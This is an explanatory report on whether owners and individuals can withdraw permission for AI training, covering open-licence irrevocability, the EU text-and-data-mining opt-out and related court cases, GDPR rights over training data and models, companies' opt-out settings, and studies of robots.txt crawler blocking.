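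An owner who moves from CC BY to a stricter Creative Commons licence therefore gains little protection from AI training. Creative Commons (2025) called this approach ineffective and warned that it could block uses the owner wants, such as translation. In September 2026 the organisation reviewed its advice in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* and left it substantially unchanged. It still advises owners to choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* states that the only way to guarantee no AI use is not to share the work, which comes too late for anyone who has already published.

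### Software licences and the 35-year rule

Creative Commons recommends against using its licences for software, so code datasets mostly depend on other terms. The Apache License 2.0 has an irrevocable copyright grant. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute modified versions to share the source code, makes its permissions irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions. Like CC BY 4.0, it gives first-time violators 30 days to fix the violation, but under the GPL the 30 days start when they receive notice.

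The MIT and BSD licences have no clause making them irrevocable, and neither does version 2 of the GPL. This matters most in the United States, where an owner can generally withdraw a non-exclusive licence that nobody paid for, whether express or implied. A user could argue that open-source developers get something in return, such as improvements and reputation, or that withdrawing a permission after encouraging people to build on it would be unfair. The first argument has some support from *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a federal appeals court recognised that authors gain economically from public licences even when no money changes hands. Courts have not settled the question for MIT and BSD code, but a user who has complied with the licence and built on the code has the better case.

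Companies that change a software licence usually change it only for new versions. In March 2024 Redis, which makes a widely used database, moved from a BSD licence to more restrictive terms. Other firms, including Amazon and Google, backed a continuation of the last BSD release under the name Valkey. Redis did not try to withdraw the BSD licence from its old code, although that licence had no irrevocability clause. A dataset builder can likewise apply the old terms to old versions and the new terms to new ones, if it knows which version it copied. The licence is often easier to prove for code than for photographs, because a code repository normally keeps the licence file that came with each version.

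US law also has an exception to irrevocability that no licence can remove. Under section 203 of the Copyright Act, an author can terminate a grant made since 1978 during a five-year window that generally opens 35 years after the grant. The right covers non-exclusive licences, and the author must give between two and ten years' notice. Creative Commons released its first licences in December 2002, so the earliest terminations could take effect in December 2037 and the earliest notices could go out in December 2027. For the freelancer's photograph, the window opens in 2056.

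The US rule that lets authors terminate copyright grants will probably do little for people who regret a public licence. It doesn't apply to work that employees make as part of their jobs, and it ends only US rights. The author must serve notice on the people who hold the grant, but could not list everyone who ever received a copy. Derivative works made before termination can stay in use, and courts would have to decide whether a trained model is one.

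People who licensed their work as children may also be able to end the licence. Creative Commons notes that in many parts of the United States they can disown some agreements once they become adults, but it knows of nobody who has tried this with one of its licences.

### CC signals

Creative Commons started a project called CC signals for owners whose wishes about AI don't fit a copyright licence. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the June 2025 draft had four stipulations, including credit for the works a model uses, and let an owner attach up to two to a file. Creative Commons expected a signal to have legal force only in some cases, such as when the person declaring it held the copyright or represented the rights holders.

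Creative Commons has since changed course. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that its community saw little use in preferences that nobody enforces. The organisation also considered rewriting the licences but decided against it, because it had deliberately limited them to copyright and because its licensors disagree deeply about AI, with some regarding any control beyond copyright as a betrayal. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), it made attribution a requirement instead of a preference and announced work on a tool that would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set terms for bulk access to their collections, with public-interest uses exempt.

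The freelancer still has nothing to apply. In *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* (July 2026), Creative Commons narrowed the plan to a pilot with a small group of collections, and in November it was still inviting collections to join. The access tool would also do little about old copies, because its terms, like a website's, would not bind people who get the same work elsewhere. Section 2(a)(5) also forbids a library that holds other people's CC BY works to add terms that restrict what recipients may do with them, so Creative Commons will have to design the tool to comply with that rule.

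### Honouring a withdrawal that the law does not require

The research group may therefore be fully entitled to use the photograph and still ask whether it should. Creative Commons tells reusers that they may choose to respect a licensor's wishes and stop using the work. Lumen Learning's *Things to Consider after CC-Licensing*, a course text for licensors, likewise suggests following the creator's new wishes out of respect.

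The argument for doing so is that many people chose these licences with human readers in mind. Creative Commons acknowledges that it did not design them for the scale or harms of commercial AI. *Yes, But Not Always* objects that agreeing to training amounts to agreeing to all future uses of the resulting models, and a photographer who ticked a box on an upload form in 2010 is unlikely to have meant that. Leaving one photograph out of a dataset is also almost no burden on the builder.

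People build on open works because they trust the permission to last. *Creative Commons and Other Open Licensing*, from Washington University in St. Louis, stresses this benefit. If contributors could withdraw permission, any one of them could disrupt an encyclopedia article written by a hundred people. In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed an eleven-line package called left-pad from npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. Software builds failed around the world until npm restored the package, which Koçulu's licence allowed it to do. Without permanent grants, an owner could also wait until a work was widely used and then demand payment.

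These arguments are strongest against a right to withdraw, and much weaker against a builder who chooses to respect a request. If the research group leaves the photograph out, the licence remains valid for everyone else, and nobody who has already built on the picture loses anything. If many requests arrive, whole subjects or languages could become scarce in the data, and if funders or publishers start to treat the courtesy as a duty, the permanence of the licence would mean less. Neither worry matters much for a single photograph in a dataset that the group has not yet published, so the group should leave it out. The case for leaving a dataset unchanged is much stronger once other people have cited it and built on it.

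## The European opt-out from text and data mining

Rightholders can exclude a work from the EU's exception for text and data mining by reserving their rights, but the 2019 copyright directive does not specify what happens to copies that miners already hold at that point.

### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

Article 4, the general exception, lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. A page that anybody can open without logging in counts as lawfully accessible. The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns or trends.

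The opt-out is in Article 4(3), under which the exception applies only if the rights holder has not "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for works online. One of the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible means. Lawyers have argued about that recital ever since, because site owners write their terms for people rather than machines.

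Article 4(2) allows miners to keep their copies for as long as necessary for mining. The directive sets no limit in years, and it does not specify whether "mining" means one project or everything a company may ever want to analyse.

Article 3 is a separate exception for research organisations, such as universities, and for libraries, museums and archives. They may copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Contract terms that forbid the copying have no effect. These institutions may keep their copies for research, including checking earlier results, if they store them securely.

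So if the research group in the running example is a university lab, the news site's block of June 2024 does not stop it from copying the articles for its own research. But Article 3 covers only copying, so the lab could not rely on it to publish a dataset containing the articles' text. In *Key Issues* (2026), a summary of its answers to a European Commission consultation, Creative Commons asks for a right to share research datasets publicly so that others can reproduce the results. Even if the lab had that right, a company that downloaded its dataset would be making its own copy, and would have to rely on Article 4 and respect any reservation.

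Germany's law implementing the directive took effect on 7 June 2021, the deadline for member states. Common Crawl, an American organisation, fetched the news site's pages three months earlier, so the first copy did not depend on Article 4. In the EU, only the copies people later made from the snapshot matter.

### A reservation that arrives after the copy

Suppose now that the research group is a German company, which needs Article 4, and that the block of June 2024 counts as a reservation. The second assumption is generous, because the news site named only GPTBot and CCBot. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court found that publishers whose robots.txt files blocked particular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, had not reserved their rights against a media monitoring firm whose crawler they had not named. The block also covers the freelancer's photograph only if the site was acting for the freelancer.

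A late reservation does not make earlier copying unlawful. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, a paper for the think tank Open Future, writes that an opt-out can apply only to copies made after it. It is harder to determine whether a company makes new copies when it trains on its old files.

On one reading, the reservation affects only future collecting. If the group downloaded the March 2021 snapshot in 2022, it may keep the articles for mining under the retention rule. Mining a text almost always requires making working copies of it, so permission to keep files for mining would be nearly useless without permission to make those copies. On this reading, the group could keep training models on the articles for as long as it had mining to do.

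On the other reading, Article 4 permits individual acts of copying, and each act has to meet the condition when it happens. Training involves many such acts. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025), developers usually copy works into a dataset, format them and process them during training and testing. If the group does this in January 2025, after the site has reserved its rights, Article 4 doesn't cover the new copies. The retention rule covers the stored file but doesn't allow anyone to make a new training set from it. The group could still keep the file to check a model it had already trained, and could use the pages of other sites in the same snapshot.

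| What happens in the EU | Reservation affects only future collecting | Each new copy must meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The group keeps a snapshot it downloaded in 2022 | Allowed while mining needs it | Allowed while mining needs it |
| In January 2025 it copies the articles from that snapshot into a new dataset | Allowed | Not allowed under Article 4 |
| It downloads the snapshot for the first time in January 2025 | Not allowed under Article 4 | Not allowed under Article 4 |
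| A developer downloads the finished dataset in April 2025 | Not allowed under Article 4 | Not allowed under Article 4 |

The last two rows matter most for the running example, because both readings lead to the same result. Anyone who first downloads the articles after June 2024 is making a new copy of a work whose owner has already refused. Article 4(3) depends on whether the rights holder has reserved the use of the work, not on whether each copy carries a notice, so the group would have a weak objection if it pointed to the site's old robots.txt in the snapshot, which refused nothing. A better objection is that a refusal is not "appropriate" if the person making the copy has no reason to visit the site where the owner published it. A court could accept that, though looking up a site's current robots.txt is easy.

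The two readings therefore lead to different results only for those who collected material before its owners objected. Under the first reading, the companies that crawled the most before then could use that material indefinitely while newcomers could not, which is a reason to doubt that reading.

Keller's principle fits the first reading, but the paper's practical advice is closer to the second. It recommends that developers set an opt-out cut-off date for each model, as near as possible to the start of training, and publish it with the model. It also recommends that, when preparing data for future models, they look for other copies of works whose owners have opted out, including copies collected before the opt-out. If developers could keep using old copies forever, a cut-off at the start of training would be hard to explain except as a courtesy. The developers of Apertus applied newer opt-outs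 to older crawls, as the second reading would require.

The second reading fits the wording better. Article 4(2) mentions only keeping copies, and the EU's Court of Justice has traditionally interpreted copyright exceptions narrowly. But a company might avoid the effect of this reading by organising its files well. A 2001 EU directive allows transient copies that form part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own, and owners cannot opt out of that exception. If the copies in a computer's working memory during training qualify, only the stored training files need Article 4. A company that had prepared those files before June 2024 could argue that it made no new lasting copies when it trained another model in 2026. Even moving the files to a new server would weaken that argument, because it makes a copy.

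Whichever reading is right, a reservation only withdraws the mining exception, as Keller points out. Another exception, or a licence like the freelancer's, can still permit the use.

A reservation also applies to a work, not a web address, so a developer who wants to honour one may have to find copies that came from other sites. Keller suggests content-derived identifiers, codes that software computes from the file itself. These work better for images and whole books than for fragments of text, and a developer would often need the owner's original file for comparison, which few owners trust developers enough to hand over. Keller also worries that this kind of searching could become another advantage for the richest companies.

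### Kneschke v. LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, over a photograph on a picture agency's website. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded the image to check whether its description matched, then included its link and description in a dataset of nearly six billion such pairs. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, already prohibited automated programs from copying anything from the site.

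Hamburg's regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024. According to the law firm REVERA's summary, the judges found that LAION could rely on the research exception because building the dataset was mining for non-commercial research. They did not decide whether the general exception applied. In passing, they leaned towards accepting an opt-out written in ordinary language as machine-readable, since software can now interpret it, but added that the answer depends on the technology available when the work is used.

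The court of appeal also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, and it did decide on the general exception. It held that a reservation must be one that software can find and act on automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown that 2021 technology could do this with the agency's terms. It also accepted that the research exception applied, and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

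According to *LAION Round 2*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, LAION had argued for a stricter test, under which a reservation counts only if software can locate, understand and classify it without risk of error, which would require a shared vocabulary. The post, written by an editor of the IETF vocabulary draft, agrees that automated systems need common terms but doubts that courts can supply them, because judges can only rule on particular facts and past technology.

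Neither ruling decides the effect of a reservation made after the download, because the agency's terms predated it. Both courts tested machine-readability as of the time of copying. The agency's 2021 terms might therefore not have stopped LAION in 2021. But if each new copy must be tested separately, the same terms, with no change in wording, could stop a company from making a new copy of the photograph in 2026, when software reads English well.

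### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the directive means, received its first case about generative AI from a court in Budapest. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a pool, with dimensions, that the article never mentioned. The claim rests on a special EU right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

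Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, published an opinion on the case on 3 November 2026. Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concerned training. Szpunar advised the judges to reject both as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers (press release on the opinion, Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

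*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concludes that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. It accepts that using works for training involves reproducing them, so a developer needs an exception. It also finds that the exception passes the three-step test in international copyright treaties, which requires exceptions to be limited to special cases, not to conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not to unreasonably harm its owner.

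*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out two limits that Szpunar attached. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to make one and mentions Google's token, Google-Extended. Even a sentence in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it. This is close to the Hamburg test but somewhat friendlier to rights holders, because current crawlers are far better than those of 2021.

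The Hungarian court did not ask about reservations made after collection. Szpunar accepts that training involves copying, which supports the reading that each new copy must meet the condition, since without copying the condition would not apply to a training run. This doesn't settle whether the retention rule already covers those copies.

The opinion treats the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. If a model is not itself a copy of its training material, its developer needs no exception to keep it, and a late reservation cannot affect it. If it is a copy, the developer may have to justify every further copy of the weights. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that a Munich court held that OpenAI's model parameters were copies of song lyrics the models had memorised, and that the mining exception did not cover such lasting copies. Szpunar's views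 on the matter carry less weight than the rest of the opinion. He warns that he will sometimes give "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions.

An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges often follow it. They began deliberating in November 2026 and had set no date for judgment, which usually comes some months after an opinion. If they follow Szpunar's main advice, they will reject the questions about training without deciding whether Article 4 covers it, leaving European developers with only a favourable opinion on that point.

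### The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the missing list

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with reservations under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive, "including through state of the art technologies". Developers who release their weights openly have the same duty. A recital applies the duty to every model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, which matters because copyright law itself applies only within national borders.

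The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The developer in the running example trained its model in April 2025 but released it in September, about a month too late to qualify for the extra time. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers to comply with reservations made under the copyright directive, but does not specify whether they must check old data against new reservations. The answer depends on the directive, which is itself unclear. If a late reservation has no effect on stored copies under the directive, a developer who ignores it has broken neither law. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address past training for models released before the duty began. Providers need not retrain these models, or remove data from them by unlearning,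 where this is impossible for past actions or would be disproportionately burdensome, provided they disclose and justify not doing so.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it and Meta refused. Measure 1.3 in its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that obey robots.txt. Signatories also promise to comply with other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used by rights holders.

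Measure 1.3 applies when companies crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. A signatory that trains on a dataset from an unconnected research group can comply without looking at any site's robots.txt. An earlier draft would have required reasonable efforts to find out how other people's datasets had handled reservations, but the drafters dropped this from the final version. In the running example, the developer could sign the Code, take the group's dataset in April 2025 and comply with Measure 1.3, even though the dataset contains articles from a site that had blocked AI crawlers ten months earlier. It would still have to meet the conditions of Article 4 when it copied the dataset in the EU.

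The Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 to establish an official set of protocols, in addition to robots.txt, that signatories should respect when they crawl. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by a trade body for picture agencies, reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. Technology companies were still warning the Commission in September 2026 against choosing the wrong protocols, and in October Creative Commons wrote that there was still "no agreed standard".

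The list would help people who opt out early, because they would know which signal a company has to read. It would do much less for people who opt out late, because it covers the form of an opt-out, not whether the opt-out affects copies already made. The Commission could answer that question in the same document by telling signatories to check the recognised protocols again before each training run.

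### Objections from both sides

Rights holders complain that their silence is treated as permission to copy, and this complaint is particularly strong for works that predate the opt-out rules. In December 2025, a reader commenting on the Wolters Kluwer post proposed accepting refusals in a site's terms, which many owners had written long before AI training was a concern.

Creative Commons also objects that companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and says developers find it hard to establish who owns a work and whether the owner has opted out. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry could help with late refusals, because developers could check it before every training run and owners could register works that appear on sites they do not control. But somebody would have to verify the claims. Keller, who considered such a registry in 2024, expected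 disputes and ownership checks to need significant resources, and suggested that AI developers should pay, at least at first.

Owners also struggle to find out whether a developer has honoured their opt-outs. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar points to the AI Act's separate requirement that providers publish a summary of their training data. The summary may not help a small news site, because under the Commission's template developers list only the largest domains they scraped, generally the top 10 percent by amount of content.

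Even if companies obey an owner's refusal, the owner may earn little from it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which no competition authority has found to be true. If they can't, a reservation keeps their articles out of a model but brings them no payment. A reservation that companies obey is still useful to a publisher that only wants to keep its work out of models.

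Technology companies mostly accept the opt-out but want it to be predictable. Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI* that compulsory but ineffective opt-out mechanisms would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and urges the Commission to support international standards instead. The paper was written for a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology firms. The warning is reasonable where protocols contradict one another, but it is less persuasive because the IETF's working group is behind schedule.

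In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Like Company case, the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision in favour of stricter rules could push Europe towards an economy of licences. In that economy, multinationals from outside Europe would sell AI as a service, and creators would still have no real power to consent and no fair share of the revenue.

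Biga (2026), in the Meta-funded policy brief *The Battle for Data*, defends the opt-out as a compromise but wants clear criteria for when a reservation is valid. Biga also argues that training may not be the best stage at which to protect creators, since copyright still applies to what a model produces. That protection helps owners who object late because it doesn't depend on when they objected. The news site could sue over a chatbot's answer that reproduced one of its 2021 articles, even if the copy used for training was lawful. It could not use this protection against a model that learned from the articles but never reproduced them.

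## Withdrawing consent for personal data

The resident whom the news site quoted by name in 2021 owns neither the article nor the photograph, so copyright does not help them. Data protection law may help, because the article contains the resident's *personal data*, meaning information about an identifiable person. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent, object to a use or demand erasure. Which of these rights applies depends mostly on the organisation's legal basis for using the data.

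### Withdrawal, objection and erasure

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and use that took place before the withdrawal stays lawful. If a developer trained a model on someone's messages with their consent, that training remains lawful even if the person withdraws consent a week later.

Scraping seldom involves consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. According to its July draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" because scrapers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect. A missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent either, so a developer cannot infer what the resident agreed to from the news site's lack of restrictions in March 2021.

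Private developers mostly rely on *legitimate interest* instead. An organisation can use data without consent on this basis if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The resident therefore has no consent to withdraw, but can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their particular situation. The organisation must then stop using the data unless it needs the data for legal claims or can show compelling grounds that override the resident's interests.

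Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase data in several cases, including when someone withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies, when an objection succeeds, or when the use was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. An organisation that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the request, which is the closest European law comes to a compulsory deletion list.

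| Right | Who can use it | What it reaches | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent (GDPR, Article 7(3)) | Anyone who consented | Later use that relied on the consent | The organisation must be able to show that the person consented |
| Objection (GDPR, Article 21) | Anyone whose data an organisation uses on the basis of legitimate interest | Further use, including of data it already holds | The person explains their situation, and the organisation must justify continuing |
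| Erasure (GDPR, Article 17) | Anyone the data describe, if a listed ground applies | Stored copies | The person may have to help locate the data, and the organisation must justify a refusal |
| Reservation of rights (copyright directive, Article 4(3)) | The rights holder | New copies; the effect on old ones is disputed | In the Hamburg appeal, the photographer had to show that software of the time could read the refusal |

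Unlike a copyright reservation, an objection clearly applies to data that an organisation already holds. If the resident objects to the research group in February 2025, the group normally has a month to respond. If the objection succeeds, the group must remove the record. If the developer has already received the dataset, the group must also tell the developer, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The resident should write to the developer as well, because the EDPB treats a scraper and a developer that reuses its dataset as separately responsible in principle.

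These rights are weak because people have to exercise them one at a time, against organisations they may never have heard of, whereas a site operator can refuse every crawler with two lines of text. The EDPB also notes that an organisation with no need to identify people does not have to do so to answer requests under Articles 15 to 20, unless the person supplies identifying details. Those articles cover erasure but not objection, though an organisation can hardly act on either if it can't find the data. The resident would do best to send the article's address with the request. The EDPB recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the addresses they scraped, with dates, so that the resident could at least find out whom to write to.

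### When a trained model still holds personal data

After training, these rights can affect the model only if it stores personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people could exercise their rights over training data and outputs but not over the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the general claim that these models do not store personal data.

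Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training material directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data from its answers, intentionally or not, are insignificant. Authorities decide case by case, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another July draft, define anonymous data as data that do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that the assessment depends on whether anyone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual.

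This test covers everyone in the training data. If a model can still output the mayor's home address, its developer cannot call it anonymous, even if the model has lost all trace of the resident. The resident's own rights, however, cover only data about the resident, and a model that was trained on one article among billions may hold nothing recoverable from it.

The opinion also considers what follows if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

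- If the model still holds personal data and the same company goes on using it, the authority decides case by case how far the original violation affects the later use.
- If a different company deploys such a model, the authority should consider whether that company properly checked that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. A previous finding by a court or regulator counts heavily here.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the original violation should not affect it.

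Authorities can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

A simple change of mind fits none of these cases, because withdrawal leaves the earlier training lawful. It affects the finished model only if using the model counts as a new use of the person's data. Using an anonymous model does not. If the model still holds the person's data, every later use needs a legal basis. A developer who relied only on consent no longer has one, and a developer who relied on legitimate interest has to answer the person's objection. People who withdraw late may therefore have a stronger claim against a model that memorises than against one that generalises well. This is a reasonable result, although they will find it hard to learn whether a model has memorised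 their data.

The EDPB's draft guidance on web scraping acknowledges that people's data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques. *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) welcomes this admission and notes another, that an organisation may not always know what it has collected. The French authority's 2025 recommendations accept that cost or technical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request about a model. The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October 2026 and has not finalised it.

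Regulators have mostly acted on data and future training. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had added a form that let Europeans object to training, whether or not they used ChatGPT. OpenAI did not have to retrain its models first. In August 2024, after the Irish authority went to court, X agreed to stop using European users' public posts from the previous three months to train its Grok model. In May 2025 a Cologne appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, partly because users could object or make their posts private. By that reasoning, a developer has a weaker case for legitimate interest if its objection process doesn't work. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, also lists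 opt-out tools among the safeguards that make a developer more likely to pass the balancing test.

### The digital omnibus

The EU is considering changes to these rules in its digital omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that delayed some AI Act deadlines is already law, but the part that amends the GDPR is not. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this should happen in February.

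According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the main change for AI is a new Article 88 bis, which would confirm that organisations may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to AI uses whatever their legal basis. That would be a modest gain for people Article 21 does not cover now, such as those whose data a company uses under a contract.

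According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission had proposed a stronger, unconditional right to object, so people would not have to explain their situation. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and his organisation argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because the article would apply anyway. That is true where a company already relies on legitimate interest, which covers most training. noyb also claims that the text would make AI uses automatically lawful, but in Cornelißen's account the balancing test remains.

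Under an explicit rule for sensitive data, such as health information, developers could hold such data only as an incidental residue and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives having to re-engineer a model as an example of when requiring removal would be unreasonable. European law would then let developers suppress the most sensitive data instead of deleting it. Developers would surely argue for the same treatment of ordinary data, such as the resident's quotation.

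The text could still change a good deal. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained in June that the AI article had disappeared, and by October it was back under a new number. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. In November, a coalition including the French human rights league urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

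### What happens when a user turns training off

Unlike the resident, people who use a chatbot or a social network have an account with a setting or a form. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta described its effect in different terms.

Anthropic was the most explicit. When it began asking consumers in August 2025 whether it could train Claude on their chats, it said that turning the setting off later would exclude both new and previously stored chats from future training runs. Their data would stay in "model training that has already started" and in finished models. Even after someone opts out, Anthropic may use chats it flags for safety review to improve its safety systems.

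OpenAI promises ChatGPT users on its help page that after they opt out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". This promise does not cover earlier conversations. Users can delete those, and OpenAI says it removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for legal or security reasons. If an opted-out user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

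Google's Keep Activity setting for Gemini also applies to future chats. Turning it off does not delete earlier chats, so users have to delete those separately. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes their activity.

Meta required European users to object to AI training through a form rather than a setting, but did not ask for reasons. Before it began training on adults' public posts and their conversations with its assistant in May 2025, it promised to "honor all objection forms", both those already received and new ones. German regulators and consumer groups urged people to object before training began, because a later objection could not retrieve data from a trained model. An objection also does not exclude photographs or posts about the objector that other users have published.

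### Do the settings honour a withdrawal?

A company could defend all of these settings by pointing out that withdrawing consent under Article 7(3) also affects only future processing. This defence is good for training that had finished before the user changed their mind, but weaker for training that was still running or had not yet started.

Old chats are the clearest problem. If a setting covers only new conversations, the user's preference on the day of each chat determines whether the company trains on it. But the GDPR requires the company to have a legal basis when it uses the data. If it relied on consent, withdrawal removes the basis for training next year's model on last year's chats. If it relied on legitimate interest, an objection also stops further use of those chats, unless the company can show compelling grounds. Anthropic's promise about stored chats is closer to what the law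 requires, since it applies the user's current choice at the start of each training run.

Anthropic's exception for training runs already under way is harder to justify. Under the GDPR, processing done before a withdrawal stays lawful, but there is no exemption for continuing a computation that has already started. If a user withdraws in the second week of a three-month run, the company goes on using the data for more than two months. A developer can't sensibly restart a run for each user, but it could often skip records that the run has not reached yet. Companies that do not mention runs under way probably treat them the same way, so Anthropic's candour shouldn't count against it.

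The settings have the least effect on models that are already trained, and the law is also least certain there. None of the four companies promises to remove a user's data from a trained model when the user turns training off. Leaving the data in the model is consistent with a withdrawal if the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test, which each company would have to demonstrate for each model. A user who wants more than the setting offers can delete old chats and send a separate objection or erasure request, which the company must answer under the GDPR.

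## How often the signals change, and who sets them

A chatbot user who turns off training has made that choice personally, but a dataset builder who finds a new opt-out line in a website's file has to guess who added it. Researchers have counted these lines since 2023, and a recent study traced who wrote them.

### The rush to block crawlers

The best-known count is *Consent in Crisis*, published in 2024 by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers. The group audited about 14,000 websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large text datasets drawn from Common Crawl. The sample included the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text to each dataset and a random 10,000 from the ten million sites that appear in all three. For each site, the group collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Internet Archive's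 Wayback Machine.

The group measured text in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. If a site's robots.txt blocked at least one AI-related crawler from the whole site, all of that site's tokens counted as restricted. A newspaper that blocked only GPTBot therefore counted as fully restricted, while one that closed half its pages to every crawler did not count as restricted.

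By this measure, the restricted share of the three datasets rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the sites that contributed the most text, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent.

C4's text is fixed and comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a site that blocked GPTBot in late 2023 did so more than four years after its pages were collected. The increase in restrictions is therefore a fairly direct measure of sites changing their minds after collection. It overstates what any one company would have to give up, because sites treat crawlers differently. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 percent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, but sites holding only 13.3 percent blocked Common Crawl.

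*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, tracks a few hundred of the most popular sites from January 2023 to April 2025, using the first stored copy of robots.txt from each day. The paper gives the number of sites variously as 428, 558 and 441, and uses 441 for its main result. At the start, 149 of these sites named at least one of 18 crawlers linked to language models, and by the end 292 did. Only 5 sites named Common Crawl's CCBot at first, and about 155 more added it later. Sites that added GPTBot did so a median of 27 days after OpenAI announced it.

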